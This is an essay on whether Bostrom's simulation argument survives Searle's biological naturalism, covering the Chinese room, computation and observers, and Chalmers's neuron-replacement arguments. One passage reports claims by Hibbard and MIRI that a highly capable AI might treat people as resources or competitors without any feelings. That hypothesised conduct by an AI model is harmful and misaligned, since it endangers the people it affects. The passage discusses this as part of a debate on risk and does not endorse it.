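# Searle's biological naturalism and the simulation argument

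## What the simulation argument assumes about consciousness

The philosopher Nick Bostrom published the simulation argument in 2003. He reasons that if advanced civilisations run large numbers of computer simulations of people, then most people with experiences like ours live in simulations, and we should expect to be among them. Anyone who thinks we do not live in a simulation should therefore not expect our descendants to run many such simulations.

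This reasoning assumes that the people in such a simulation would have conscious experiences. The American philosopher John Searle rejected that claim. According to his view, biological naturalism, consciousness is a biological phenomenon caused by brain processes, and running a program is never enough to produce it. If Searle is right, a computer could simulate billions of people without any of them being conscious. How much this would weaken Bostrom's argument depends on exactly what he assumed about consciousness and where he used that assumption.

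### From computing power to three alternatives

In *Are you living in a computer simulation?*, Bostrom (2003) imagines a "posthuman" civilisation with most of the technology that physical law and the supply of matter and energy allow. Such a civilisation could run what he calls ancestor-simulations, which simulate the whole mental history of humankind in enough detail that the people inside would notice nothing odd. To save computation, the programmers could omit the microscopic structure of the Earth's interior, store distant stars in compressed form, and fill in the view through an electron microscope only when somebody looks. Most of the computation would go into simulating the brains.

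Bostrom puts that cost at 10^33 to 10^36 operations for all of human history, and the speed of a computer with the mass of a large planet at 10^42 operations per second, so that a single machine could run an ancestor-simulation with less than a millionth of its power for one second. (The factors he multiplies to get the cost actually come to roughly ten times his range, but he allows for errors of several orders of magnitude, and the slip changes nothing.)

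He then counts people, using four quantities:

- f_P is the fraction of human-level technological civilisations that survive to reach a posthuman stage.
- f_I is the fraction of posthuman civilisations that are interested in running ancestor-simulations, or that contain individuals with both the interest and the means.
- N_I is the average number of ancestor-simulations that an interested civilisation runs.
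- f_sim is the fraction of all observers with human-type experiences who live in simulations.

They fit together like this:

f_sim = f_P f_I N_I / (f_P f_I N_I + 1)

The formula divides the number of simulated people by the total number of people. Let H be the average number of people who live in a civilisation before it becomes posthuman. Each civilisation has one real history, with H people in it, and an average of f_P f_I N_I simulated histories, each of which Bostrom assumes also has H people. H therefore cancels, and the 1 in the denominator represents the real history.

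Suppose that one civilisation in ten reaches the posthuman stage, that one in ten of those is interested in running ancestor-simulations, and that each interested civilisation runs a million of them. Out of every hundred civilisations, ten become posthuman and one of those ten runs simulations, so there are a million simulated histories and a hundred real ones. In the formula, f_P f_I N_I is 0.1 × 0.1 × 1,000,000 = 10,000, and f_sim is 10,000/10,001, or about 0.9999.

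If N_I were a million, real people would make up at least half of the total only if f_P f_I were one in a million or less. Bostrom thinks N_I would be far larger than a million, given the computing power available. So at least one of three things must be true: almost no civilisations at our level reach the posthuman stage (f_P is close to zero), almost no posthuman civilisations care to run ancestor-simulations (f_I is close to zero), or almost everybody with experiences like ours lives in a simulation (f_sim is close to one).

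The argument does not settle which of its three alternatives is true. In the 2003 paper, Bostrom recommends spreading one's confidence roughly evenly over them. In *The Simulation Argument FAQ* (2025), he gives the idea that we live in a simulation a "substantial probability" but declines to give a figure. *The Simulation Argument*, the web page on which Bostrom collects the debate, lists a 2011 paper he wrote with Marcin Kulczycki that reports a bug in the original argument's arithmetic and two ways of patching it, both of which keep the conclusion.

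### From a fraction to a belief

f_sim is a fact about a population. To get from there to what any one person should believe, Bostrom uses a rule that he calls the bland indifference principle. Suppose you know that a fraction x of all observers with human-type experiences live in simulations, and you have no information that makes your own experiences more likely, or less, to be simulated ones. Then your credence that you live in a simulation should be x.

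Bostrom gives an example from genetics. Suppose x per cent of people carry a certain sequence in their "junk" DNA, with no effect that anyone could notice outside a laboratory. Until your DNA has been sequenced, you should put your chance of carrying it at x per cent. This holds even though carriers have different minds and lives from everyone else, because nothing about a person's mind or life indicates whether they have the sequence. He adds that if everyone bets on being where most people are, most people will win.

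The principle covers only the question of which observer you are. It does not require dividing your confidence equally among rival hypotheses whenever evidence is short, a much broader rule that leads to well-known paradoxes. Some critics still resist this step. According to Bostrom's page on the debate, the philosopher Brian Weatherson is willing to accept the argument up to this last step, but examines four readings of the principle and argues that none of them works. Bostrom replied that Weatherson had misinterpreted the principle and had not addressed the original paper's arguments for it.

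### Who counts as an observer

The formula and the indifference principle both concern observers, by which Bostrom means people who have experiences. A simulated person who behaves like a human being but feels nothing adds nothing to the numerator of f_sim. If every simulated person in the worked case were like that, the computers would still run a million simulated histories, but there would be no simulated observers, and f_sim would drop from 0.9999 to 0. Civilisations could then survive, take an interest in their ancestors and simulate them by the million, and all three of Bostrom's alternatives would be false. His formula has no term for this possibility because he assumes from the start that the simulated people are conscious.

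Bostrom himself counts only conscious beings as observers. He discusses selective simulations, in which the computer fully simulates only one person and the rest of humanity are "shadow-people", simulated in just enough detail that the one real inhabitant doesn't notice. He calculates that there would have to be about 100 billion times as many of these single-person simulations as ancestor-simulations for most simulated persons to live in them. That figure makes sense only if shadow-people don't count, so that a single-person simulation holds one observer while an ancestor-simulation holds something like 100 billion. In the FAQ, he also suggests that simulators might render the extras with techniques that need little computation and produce no conscious experience, and reserve detailed simulation for a few "real observers".

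Bostrom already accepts that some simulated people might not be conscious, but his argument requires those with fully simulated brains to be conscious.

### The exact premise

Bostrom calls the premise substrate-independence and states it in two ways. He first writes that mental states "can supervene on any of a broad class of physical substrates". (If mental states supervene on physical ones, there can be no mental difference without some physical difference.) He then says that a system can have conscious experiences provided that it "implements the right sort of computational structures and processes", so silicon processors could in principle produce them as well as neurons do.

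The claim that minds do not depend on neurons is different from the claim that consciousness is software. Somebody could believe that a silicon device with the right physical properties might be conscious, but deny that any program could supply those properties. Bostrom needs the claim about computation because an ancestor-simulation is a program, and the name "substrate-independence" understates that claim. When he put the argument to a wider public in the *Times Higher Education Supplement* in May 2003, a reader named Richard Wilson wrote in to object that he had conflated the two claims, and that the first does not imply the second. Wilson was right about the logic, but his objection has less force against the journal paper, where Bostrom states the computational claim explicitly.

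Bostrom also keeps that claim weak. He needs only that, as a matter of fact, "a computer running a suitable program would be conscious". This need not be true by the meaning of the word "conscious" or in every possible world. Coherently imagining a perfect silicon copy of a brain with no inner life therefore does not refute him, so long as such copies would have an inner life in the actual world.

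Bostrom's argument assumes that experience arises whenever a computer replicates the structure of a human brain's computational processes in fine enough detail. The level he suggests is that of individual synapses, the junctions at which neurons pass signals to one another. He does not need to assume that behaving like a person is enough. He can allow that a program might pass the Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass for a human being in written conversation, and act like a person in every other situation too, yet feel nothing. His assumption is much weaker than what many enthusiasts for machine consciousness would assert, but it still implies that a certain kind of computation is sufficient for consciousness, which Searle denies.

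Neurotransmitters, nerve growth factors and other chemicals smaller than a synapse affect how people think and learn. Bostrom accepts this and does not claim that the effects are small. His thesis is that these chemicals affect experience only through their direct or indirect influence on the brain's computational activity. For example, a drug that lifts somebody's mood changes how readily certain neurons fire, and on Bostrom's view a simulation that gets the changed firing right has captured everything about the drug that matters to how the person feels. If experience cannot differ unless synaptic discharges differ, the simulators can stop at the level of the synapse, or even at a coarser one.

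That condition could fail in two ways. The computation that matters may happen at a finer grain, inside the synapses or in the neuron's branching fibres. The simulators would then need more computing power, but probably no more than Bostrom's estimates leave room for. Or the chemistry may contribute to experience directly rather than through computation. More detail would not help in that case, because even a finer simulation would only represent the chemicals, not contain them. Bostrom's wording rules out this second possibility by assumption.

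### Functionalism and computational functionalism

Bostrom says that he does not rely on "any very strong version of functionalism or computationalism". Functionalism is the view that a mental state is fixed by its causal role in a system, whatever the system is made of. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Functionalism* (2004) uses pain as a simplified example. On such a theory, pain is the state that bodily injury tends to cause and that tends to produce the belief that something is wrong with the body, the desire to be rid of the state, anxiety, and wincing or moaning. Some kind of neural activity plays that role in humans, and if a silicon state plays it in a Martian, then on this theory the Martian is also in pain.

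Computational functionalism is the stronger view that carrying out the right computation is sufficient for consciousness. David Chalmers defends a thesis of this kind in *A Computational Foundation for the Study of Cognition*. He also argues that a physical system carries out a computation when its causal structure mirrors the computation's formal structure.

People often move from functionalism to computational functionalism without noticing, but the step needs an argument, as Eric Schwitzgebel explains in *Bare Functionalism Versus Digital Computational Functionalism*. Functionalism defines a mental state by its causes and effects, much as a poison can be defined as something that tends to sicken or kill whoever swallows it. A substance with no tendency to make anybody actually ill is not a poison, and a functionalist can likewise insist that a state with no tendency to produce actual screaming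 and avoidance is not pain. When a woman in an ancestor-simulation burns her hand and screams, no air moves and only the state of a computer changes. A functionalist who requires concrete effects can therefore deny that she is in pain, but a computational functionalist cannot, because the abstract pattern of inputs, internal states and outputs is the same as in a flesh-and-blood woman.

Schwitzgebel also points out that a functionalist can deny that the mind is computational. On some accounts, a process is a computation only if it works on variables whose physical make-up does not matter, as with 0s and 1s. Many causal processes do not meet this condition, and a functionalist may hold that some of them are essential to having a mind. Someone could also accept that the mind is computational but doubt that *digital* computation is enough, since the brain may compute in some other way. Bostrom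 must also assume that digital computation is enough, because the machines in his estimates carry out instructions and store bits.

Functionalism alone does not imply Bostrom's premise, but computational functionalism does if the right computation occurs in the brain at about the level of synapses and a digital machine can carry it out. The premise does not imply computational functionalism, because someone could accept it for faithful copies of human brains and have no opinion about any other program. In that sense, Bostrom is right that he avoids the very strong versions of these views. But by a faithful copy he means one that copies the computation, so limiting the premise to such copies does not answer someone who holds that computation is never sufficient for consciousness, in brains or in anything else.

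### What support Bostrom offers

The 2003 paper contains no argument for the premise. Bostrom mentions that others have argued for it, grants that it is "not entirely uncontroversial", and says that he will "take it as a given". A correspondent on a mailing list had suggested that the argument assumed a strongly materialist view of consciousness and that Bostrom should say so. Bostrom replied in December 2001 that this was his substrate-independence assumption, that he did not argue for it in the paper, and that it had fairly wide support among philosophers of mind. He gave no figures for that support, and Wilson's letter disputed it.

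The philosopher Anthony Brueckner objected to Bostrom's argument on the grounds that simulated people could never really build a computer, and so could never create further conscious people inside it. In *The Simulation Argument: Some Explanations*, Bostrom (2008) answered that one program can run another, and that the inner program's computation then really takes place in the circuits of the outermost machine. Given substrate-independence, which he said "underpins the entire simulation argument", the people in the inner simulation could be as conscious as anybody else. This reply establishes that the inner computation is real, but it relies on substrate-independence for the further claim that such a computation can produce a mind.

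Bostrom's 2025 FAQ has nineteen questions, on topics such as glitches, infinite universes and religion, but none is about whether simulated people would be conscious. In explaining how his argument differs from older sceptical puzzles, he writes that it relies crucially on empirical premises about future technology. He does not mention its philosophical premise, that the right program running on the right computer would be conscious. Bostrom declared this assumption in the original paper and may reason from it, but his three alternatives are exhaustive only for readers who accept it.

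## Searle's case that simulating a mind does not produce one

Searle's main argument against Bostrom's premise predates the simulation argument by more than twenty years. In *Minds, brains, and programs* (1980), he attacked what he called strong AI, the claim that a computer with the right program literally understands things and has other mental states. He did not object to weak AI, the use of computers as tools for studying the mind.

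### The Chinese room

Searle used the example of a program by Roger Schank and colleagues at Yale that answered questions about stories. In a story of the kind it handled, a man orders a hamburger at a restaurant, finds it burned to a crisp and storms out without paying. Readers asked whether he ate it would say no, although the story doesn't include that detail. Schank's program could give the same sort of answer because it had general information about restaurants. Supporters of strong AI concluded that the machine understood the story.

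Searle, who knows no Chinese, imagines himself locked in a room. People outside hand him three batches of Chinese writing and a set of rules in English. The rules tell him how to match the symbols by their shapes and which symbols to hand back. Unknown to him, the first batch contains background information, the second a story and the third questions about the story, which he answers with the symbols he hands back. He eventually gets so good at this that nobody outside could tell his answers from a native speaker's, yet he still doesn't understand a word of Chinese. A computer following the same rules has nothing that he lacks, so Searle concludes that it doesn't understand Chinese either.

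In *Is the Brain a Digital Computer?* (1990), Searle restates the reasoning behind the example, which runs as follows:

1. A program consists of formal rules for manipulating symbols. It has only a syntax.
2. Minds have contents. A thought is about something, so it has a semantics.
3. Syntax is not the same as semantics, and is not sufficient for it.
4. Therefore, running a program is not sufficient for having a mind.

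Searle regards the third premise as a simple logical truth. Chalmers objects in *A Computational Foundation for the Study of Cognition* that the argument confuses a program with a machine running it. A program is a syntactic object, but a running computer is a physical system in which voltages affect one another much as neurons do, and that physical causation might be enough for meaning even if syntax isn't. Searle's 1980 paper contains an answer to this. The only causal power the program needs from its hardware is the power to produce the next step. The hardware will have other causal powers, but the same program could run on hardware that lacked them, so whatever they produce can't be attributed to the program.

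The Chinese room tests for understanding, whereas Bostrom's premise is about experience. A newborn baby presumably feels pain without understanding any language, and someone could accept that symbols mean nothing to a computer but still think the right program would feel pain. Searle treats the two cases alike, writing that love and pain are neither harder nor easier for a computer than thinking, because in every case it has only an input, an output and a program in between. But his thought experiment tests only for understanding, so his denial that programs can feel depends more on his account of how brains produce conscious states.

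According to the "systems reply", the man is only one part of a larger system that includes the rules and the scratch paper, and the whole system understands Chinese. Searle answers that the man could memorise the rules and do all the work in his head. He would then contain the entire system and still not understand Chinese. Searle's answer assumes that a man's head cannot contain an understanding that he doesn't share. Chalmers rejects this assumption. He holds that the memorised program and the man's own mind would be two separate systems in one physical space, and that the man would no more share the program's experiences than he would share the experiences of an ant that crawled inside his skull.

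Searle sees no reason to believe in this second mind except that the system produces the right answers, and whether right answers are enough is the point in dispute. He adds that we could also describe the stomach as processing information, and nobody thinks it understands anything. These are fair complaints about the systems reply, but they don't prove it false. The thought experiment shows that someone can run a program without coming to understand what it is about. Searle needs a further reason to conclude that nothing in the room understands.

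### A program that copies every neuron

Schank's program had little in common with a brain, but Searle also considered a "brain simulator", which reproduces the sequence of neuron firings at the synapses of a Chinese speaker's brain while she understands a story and answers questions about it. The machine could run many programs in parallel, as the brain seems to. Those who think the machine understands argue that anyone who denies this must also deny that the woman understands, since both are doing the same thing at the level of the synapses.

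The brain simulator case is very close to Bostrom's premise, which also concerns a copy of the brain's workings at about the level of synapses. If Searle's answer to it succeeds, that answer also applies to the people in an ancestor-simulation.

Searle first remarks that this is an odd reply from a supporter of strong AI, because the theory's appeal was that we could understand the mind without knowing how the brain works. He then changes the thought experiment. The man in the room now operates an elaborate set of water pipes, with one connection for every synapse in the Chinese speaker's brain. When Chinese symbols come in, he looks up in his English rules which valves to open and close. After he has made all the right "firings", the answer comes out at the far end. The man doesn't understand Chinese, and Searle thinks it absurd to suppose that the pipes do, or that the man and the pipes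 do together. To anyone tempted by that last idea, he replies that the man could in principle work through the whole network in his imagination.

Searle argues that the simulator copies the wrong things about the brain. It reproduces the formal structure of neuron firings but leaves out the brain's causal properties, in particular its ability to produce mental states.

It is hard to know how far to trust our reactions to this example. A human brain has about a hundred trillion synapses. A man who opened one valve a second would need about three million years to open a valve for each one, and nobody has reliable intuitions about a machine like that. Searle can reply that speed makes no difference in principle, since doing a meaningless task faster doesn't give it a meaning. His question about where the understanding is in the pipes causes him more trouble, because one could ask the same about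 a brain. No single neuron understands Chinese, and Searle himself thinks that understanding belongs to the brain as a whole. He therefore needs an independent reason to think that neurons can jointly produce understanding and pipes cannot.

Searle returned to the point in a 1982 review of *The Mind's I*, a collection edited by Douglas Hofstadter and the philosopher Daniel Dennett. In the review, which led to a published exchange with Dennett, he imagined a computer made of old beer cans and worked by levers and windmills. It simulates the neuron firings of a thirsty person until a can pops up bearing the words "I am thirsty". Searle thought it obvious that the machine would not be thirsty. The example is closer to Bostrom's concerns than the Chinese room is, because thirst is a feeling, but like the water pipes example, it relies on the reader's sense that such a machine couldn't possibly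 feel anything.

Searle also considered a robot that behaves exactly like a person and has a brain-simulating computer in its skull. He agreed that we could not resist attributing a mind to it, but only while we knew nothing more about it. Once we learned that a formal program accounted for everything the robot did, we would no longer have a reason to attribute a mind to it. By this standard, a simulated woman's complaint of a headache would give her programmers no evidence that she had one, since they would already know which program had produced the complaint.

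### Fires, storms and milk

Searle argues that people who think a simulated mind would be a mind confuse simulation with duplication. A simulation models a process, whereas a duplicate has the same real properties. He points out that nobody expects a computer simulation of a five-alarm fire to burn the neighbourhood down, or a simulated rainstorm to leave us drenched, and that nobody would try to make milk by simulating lactation. He sees no more reason to expect simulated understanding to be real understanding.

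The analogy proves that simulating something does not, in general, produce it. This refutes the view that a simulated brain must be conscious simply because the simulation is accurate. But it doesn't prove that consciousness is like fire or milk in this respect. Some simulations seem to do the real thing. A program that simulates a pocket calculator gives sums you can use in your tax return, and one that simulates a chess player can beat you at chess.

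Chalmers explains the difference with the idea of an organisational invariant, a property that any system with the same pattern of causal interaction must share. Being a hurricane is not such a property, because a hurricane has to involve wind and air, and neither is digestion, because something has to break down food. Chalmers argues that consciousness is an organisational invariant, so a computer with the same pattern of causal interaction as a brain would be conscious. Searle's analogy assumes that consciousness is not an organisational invariant. Harnad (2012) sides with Searle in *The causal topography of cognition*, holding that a computer can simulate the causal structure of cognition but cannot implement it.

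Searle's examples also describe the simulation from the outside. A simulated storm doesn't wet the programmers, but that isn't evidence about whether the simulated people it falls on feel cold, which is what Bostrom's argument depends on.

### Biological naturalism

Searle compares consciousness to milk because, under biological naturalism, both are biological products. He holds that brain processes cause conscious states and that these states are themselves features of the brain. He liked to compare this with water, which is liquid because of how its molecules behave, although no single molecule is liquid. His theory has no place for a soul, and he accuses strong AI of a kind of dualism because, on that view, the mind has no essential connection to the physical properties of the brain.

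If brains cause consciousness, then anything else that causes it must have causal powers equal to theirs. Searle calls this a trivial consequence. Critics have often taken him to mean that only neurons can be conscious, but in a 1990 letter to The New York Review of Books, he denied ever holding that a computer would fail to be conscious "because it was made of transistors and not of neurons". For him, the test is whether a system has the relevant powers. In the 1980 paper, he allows that Martians might have minds although their brains are made of different stuff. He calls this an empirical question, like whether something with a chemistry different from chlorophyll's could carry out photosynthesis.

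Searle accepts that people might build a conscious machine. He thinks it obvious that an artificial nervous system sufficiently like ours could think, and that a system using other chemical principles might too. Some critics predicted that engineers would eventually build devices with whatever causal processes consciousness requires. Searle had no objection, except that their prediction abandoned the original claim, which was about programs.

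An artificial brain would not need all the causal powers of a real one. In his 2014 review of Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, Searle compared it to an artificial heart. Engineers may use computer models to design the heart, but the finished device must pump blood, which no model does. Ned O'Gorman, writing in The Hedgehog Review (2014), objected that an artificial heart duplicates a real one only in some respects, since it may not skip a beat in a moment of terror or grow stronger with exercise. Searle can accept this, because pumping is the power that matters in a heart. But nobody knows which of the brain's powers matters. In his 1990 letter, Searle described the processes that cause consciousness as "still largely unknown", so his theory gives us no way to examine a machine and tell whether it has the powers needed for consciousness.

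Searle's theory allows for a conscious digital computer, if its circuits happened to have the right causal powers. But the consciousness would then be due to the hardware, whereas Bostrom's simulation argument requires the program to determine what experiences there are. The same program might produce no consciousness on a different machine, and even a conscious computer's experiences might not match those of the people it was simulating.

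Bostrom can agree with Searle that brains cause consciousness, but they disagree about which feature of the brain is responsible. Bostrom assumes that copying the brain's computational structure is enough to produce consciousness, whereas Searle thinks that structure is only a "formal shadow" of what the brain does. Biological naturalism is Searle's position rather than an argument for it. His arguments are the Chinese room, the water pipes and the comparison with other biological processes.

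### Whether computation depends on an observer

Searle would not accept the pocket calculator as an example of a simulation that does the real thing. In his 1990 address, he argued that nothing computes independently of an observer. When a circuit multiplies six by eight, all that physically happens is a series of electrical changes, some of which people interpret as numbers. Similarly, an object found in nature might have the shape of a chair, but it would function as one only if somebody used it or regarded it that way.

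In the address, Searle takes it as obvious that a brain can be simulated, in the same sense as the weather or the New York stock market. He asks whether the brain, or anything else, is a computer in its own right. Engineers can build a computer out of cogs, water pipes or even trained pigeons, because all that matters is that somebody can treat its states as 0s and 1s. A carburettor can also be made of different materials, such as brass or steel, but it has to produce a particular physical effect, which pigeons can't do.

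Searle draws two conclusions from this. One is that everything is a computer. He says the wall behind him is running the word processor WordStar, because some pattern of molecular movement in it matches the program's formal structure. The other, which he considers more serious, is that a thing's physical properties alone never determine whether it is computing. Preston, in a conference paper that separates the two arguments, explains how the second bears on the mind. A mental state's content doesn't depend on an observer, so if computation does, it can never be sufficient for mental content. The same reasoning applies to consciousness, since a person in pain is in pain however anyone interprets her brain.

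Chalmers answers the argument about the wall in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?* (1996), which is mainly a reply to a similar argument by the philosopher Hilary Putnam. Suppose a simple program switches back and forth between two states, A and B. Putnam takes an ordinary object, such as a rock, over seven minutes and labels its physical condition in each odd minute A and in each even minute B. The rock has gone through the sequence ABABABA, so it seems to have run the program.

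Chalmers replies that a system runs a program only if its states are connected in the right way. Whenever it is in state A, it must reliably go into state B, even if outside conditions had been slightly different. The same must hold for all the program's other states, including those that never come up on a particular run, and nothing about the rock ensures this.

Chalmers admits that the requirement is too weak for very simple programs. If a program has no inputs and its states have no internal parts, any object containing something like a clock and a dial could satisfy it. He therefore proposes that a computation relevant to the mind should have states with many separate components, each corresponding to its own region of the physical system. A program whose state has 1,000 components, each with ten possible values, has 10^1000 possible overall states, and the physical system must move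 from each one to the correct next state. Chalmers calculates that an arbitrary set of physical states would have less than one chance in (10^1000)^(10^1000) of meeting all these conditions. A wall would almost certainly fail to meet them, while a computer can because engineers designed it to.

Chalmers found that his definition still lets in some imaginary systems that shouldn't count, though they would outgrow the known universe within a fraction of a second of brain time. Bishop (2002), in *Counterfactuals cannot count*, argues that, over a limited period, every open physical system goes through the same sequence of states as a program on one particular run. This is weaker than the claim that every object runs every program. But if a person's experience depends only on what actually happens in her brain, going through the same states seems to be enough, and ordinary objects would be conscious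 if programs were. To avoid this, Chalmers has to say that experience also depends on what the system would have done in other circumstances.

Searle had already conceded in 1990 that a stricter definition of computation, one that took account of the causal relations between a program's states, could probably exclude the wall. He thought his deeper point would still hold, because somebody would still have to interpret the pattern as a computation. Chalmers grants that the description depends on an observer in a weak sense, since a single machine runs many programs at once and we choose which to talk about. But he argues that whether the machine runs any given program is an objective matter.

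Bostrom could restate his premise without the word "computation", and say that experience arises wherever a physical system has the same causal pattern as a working human brain. That claim doesn't depend on an observer's interpretation, and Searle accepts that such patterns are real and that we could discover a pattern of events in a brain that matches some program. He would still deny that the pattern is sufficient for consciousness, but his argument about observers doesn't support that denial. Chalmers's account of computation doesn't prove that the pattern is sufficient either. He calls the account the easy half of the story, and says that it is neither implausible nor obvious that minds arise from causal organisation.

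### Searle on Bostrom

Searle's known direct response to Bostrom is "What Your Computer Can't Know", in the October 9, 2014 issue of The New York Review of Books. It reviews *Superintelligence*, in which Bostrom warns that machines far more intelligent than people might destroy us, together with a book by the philosopher Luciano Floridi. Searle repeats his view that computation and information exist only relative to conscious users. He concludes that we needn't fear computers deciding to kill us, because "the machinery has no beliefs, desires, and motivations".

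Several readers replied that a machine can be dangerous without having any real motives. In *Comment on John Searle's "What Your Computer Can't Know"* (2014), Bill Hibbard argued that the danger lies in what such machines would do, whether or not they are conscious. MIRI, an institute that studies the risks of advanced AI, argued similarly in *Brooks and Searle on AI volition and timelines* (2015) that a system that is very good at planning might treat people as resources or competitors without feeling anything towards them. MIRI also noted that Bostrom's definition of superintelligence was "noncommittal regarding qualia", the felt qualities of experience. In a footnote, Bostrom wrote that he disagreed with Searle about whether a machine could have true intentionality, but that the question seemed irrelevant.

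Searle, who died in September 2025 (*Do Androids Dream?*, Quillette, 2025), does not appear to have written about the simulation argument. Others have used his views to object to it. Their objection is better than the one he made to *Superintelligence*, because the simulation argument counts only conscious people, whereas a machine could be dangerous without being conscious.

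## Whether copying the brain's organisation copies its consciousness

Functionalists answer Searle's storm analogy by comparing consciousness to arithmetic, which a simulation really carries out, rather than to the weather. The neuroscientist Anil Seth, who doubts that digital computers can be conscious, accepts in *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism* that simulating a computation also carries it out. But he denies that we have good reason to think consciousness is a computation.

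Someone might reply that a simulated storm would feel wet to the simulated people caught in it. Seth answers that this assumes simulated people can feel, which is the point in dispute. The storm analogy therefore doesn't help either side. Anyone who thinks consciousness is an organisational invariant needs a separate argument.

### Replacing neurons one by one

The best-known argument comes from Chalmers (1995), in *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia*. He argues that any system with the same organisation as a conscious system, at a fine enough grain, has exactly the same kind of experience. To specify an organisation, one lists the system's components, the states each can be in, and how each component's next state depends on the previous states of all the components and on inputs from outside. The grain is fine enough if this specification determines how the system is disposed to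 behave. Chalmers thinks the level of neurons is probably fine enough for a brain. Like Bostrom, he makes his claim only about the actual world, so imaginable exceptions don't refute it.

He begins by supposing that the principle is false, so that a robot with silicon chips in place of neurons, organised exactly like his own brain, could feel nothing. He then imagines a series of cases between himself and the robot. In the first, a chip replaces one neuron and responds to its electrical and chemical inputs just as the neuron did, using tiny converters to translate them into digital signals and back. In the second, another chip replaces a neighbouring neuron, and the two chips exchange digital signals directly. By the end of the series, chips have replaced all the neurons. His behaviour stays the same throughout because the organisation does.

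Chalmers imagines being at a basketball game with a throbbing headache, surrounded by a shouting crowd and bright red and yellow uniforms. The person at one end of the series experiences all this, and the robot at the other end supposedly experiences nothing. If so, experience must either vanish suddenly or fade somewhere along the series. If it does neither, the robot is conscious too.

If experience vanished suddenly, replacing a single neuron could wipe out all of a person's experience. Swapping the neuron and its chip back and forth could then switch that experience on and off. Chalmers knows of no other law of nature with a jump like this, and sees no reason why the jump should come at one replacement rather than another.

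If experience faded, somebody halfway along, whom Chalmers calls Joe, would see bright red uniforms as pale pink and feel a slight twinge instead of a headache. He would still admire the vivid uniforms and complain about the headache, because his behaviour wouldn't have changed. He would be conscious and reason as well as anybody, yet be wrong about almost everything he was experiencing. When people fall asleep, their abilities fade along with their experience, but Joe's wouldn't. Some blind patients insist that they can see, but Chalmers says that their ability to form beliefs is damaged, whereas Joe's is intact. Chalmers concludes that experience most likely doesn't fade and that the robot is conscious. He regards this as a reason to find the alternatives implausible, not as a proof.

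According to Andreas Mogensen's *How to resist the Fading Qualia Argument* (2025), the philosopher Ned Block thinks that someone whose introspection goes as badly wrong as Joe's has a defect. Chalmers says that Joe is functioning normally because his organisation is normal, but whether organisation is all that matters is the question Chalmers set out to answer. Mogensen agrees that this is a weakness in the argument, though he suspects that somebody could repair it.

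### Searle's version of the experiment

In *The Rediscovery of the Mind* (1992), Searle imagined doctors gradually replacing a patient's brain with silicon chips, and considered three outcomes. The chips might preserve her mind and behaviour, she might slowly become paralysed, or her experience might shrink while her behaviour stayed the same. In a passage Chalmers quotes about the third outcome, the doctors hold up a red object and ask the patient what she sees. She wants to cry out that she is going blind, but she hears her own voice, out of her control, say that she sees a red object. Her experience eventually disappears without anyone else being able to tell.

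Biological naturalism allows the first outcome, because silicon might turn out to have the necessary causal powers. Chalmers sets the second aside, since a paralysed patient no longer has the same organisation. The third is a real alternative to Chalmers's description of Joe, who is mistaken about his experience, because Searle's patient knows that hers is disappearing but can't say so.

Chalmers objects that nothing in the patient's head could produce her panic. Her remaining neurons are doing exactly what they would have done if she were calmly looking at a red object, and Searle would hardly attribute the panic to the chips. The objection is awkward for Searle because he holds that brain processes cause mental states, so he would have to say that part of the brain activity behind a calm thought can produce terror by itself. He could say instead that the patient's experience fades without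 her realising it, but she would then be in Joe's position.

### Dancing qualia

Even if the fading argument works, the robot might have different experiences from ours, such as seeing blue where a person sees red. Chalmers has a second argument, against this possibility. Suppose he sees red, his silicon double sees blue, and ten steps lead from him to the double, each replacing a tenth of the brain. Red and blue are too different to be linked by ten unnoticeable changes, so at least one step must make a noticeable difference.

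Chalmers then imagines installing the silicon circuit from that step in his own head, next to the neurons that do the same job, with a switch to choose between them. When he flips the switch, his experience of the apple on his desk changes from red to blue, and it changes back when he flips the switch again. His qualia "dance", but because his organisation is the same in both switch positions, he notices nothing, even while staring at the apple. Chalmers found this harder to believe than fading, although according to Mogensen he now considers the fading argument stronger.

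Seth points out that people's experience can change without their experiencing the change. This happens in ordinary life, but the point is less convincing when somebody is watching an apple for a change of colour. Chalmers adds that the molecules in our neurons are constantly changing in ways that don't affect what the neurons do. If such details determined the quality of experience, the colours we experience might be changing now without our noticing.

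Chalmers admits that his argument doesn't fully cover systems that run at different speeds, because a very fast circuit couldn't simply take over from slow neurons. This gap applies to ancestor-simulations, which might run much faster than real life. But he thinks it would be arbitrary for speed to change the quality of experience if nothing else about the hardware could.

### A way between fading and vanishing

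Mogensen argues that someone who thinks consciousness requires a biological brain can deny that experience fades or suddenly vanishes as chips replace neurons. Suppose that an experience is a pattern of activity across a whole brain. The pattern stays the same during the replacement, but it becomes less clear that it is a pattern of *brain* activity, because there is no exact number of neurons that a brain must contain. He compares this to replacing the bronze in a statue of Aristotle with gold, one tiny piece at a time. At some stage there is no definite answer to whether the statue is a bronze, but it still depicts Aristotle.

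In the same way, there would be no definite answer to whether Joe still has the original, vivid experience, but he would definitely not have a fainter one. Nobody who is definitely conscious would be wrong about what she was experiencing, and it would not be true of any particular chip that it had switched experience off.

Some philosophers believe that every vague term has an exact boundary, even if nobody can discover it. On their view, one particular replacement would end Joe's experience, and Mogensen thinks they can accept this. If you write a sentence about bright yellow socks again and again, pressing more lightly each time, the writing gets fainter, but it still describes bright yellow socks until there is no sentence left. What Joe experiences could likewise stay vivid until the physical process behind it was too degraded to support any experience.

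Mogensen's response assumes that consciousness can have borderline cases and that the parts of an experience are conscious only because they belong to a larger whole. Both assumptions are controversial. Without the second, if the surgeons replaced all the neurons involved in vision first, the patient might be blind but sincerely insist that she could see. Searle accepted something like the second assumption, describing individual experiences as features of a single field of consciousness. But Mogensen cites him among the philosophers who reject borderline cases, so Searle could not have used this response without changing his mind about them.

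Mogensen shows that a biological theory of consciousness can survive the fading argument, but he gives no independent reason to think it is true. His response begins by assuming that an experience has to be a pattern of brain activity.

### Whether silicon could do a neuron's job

The discussion so far has assumed that a chip can do everything a neuron does. The philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith (2023), in *Simulation Scenarios and Philosophy*, argues that replacing neurons will always change how the brain works. A signal might arrive a millisecond late, and a hand might move a millimetre further. These differences would be tiny at first but could grow as more chips went in. Experience might then fade along with other changes in the brain and behaviour, rather than while everything else stayed the same.

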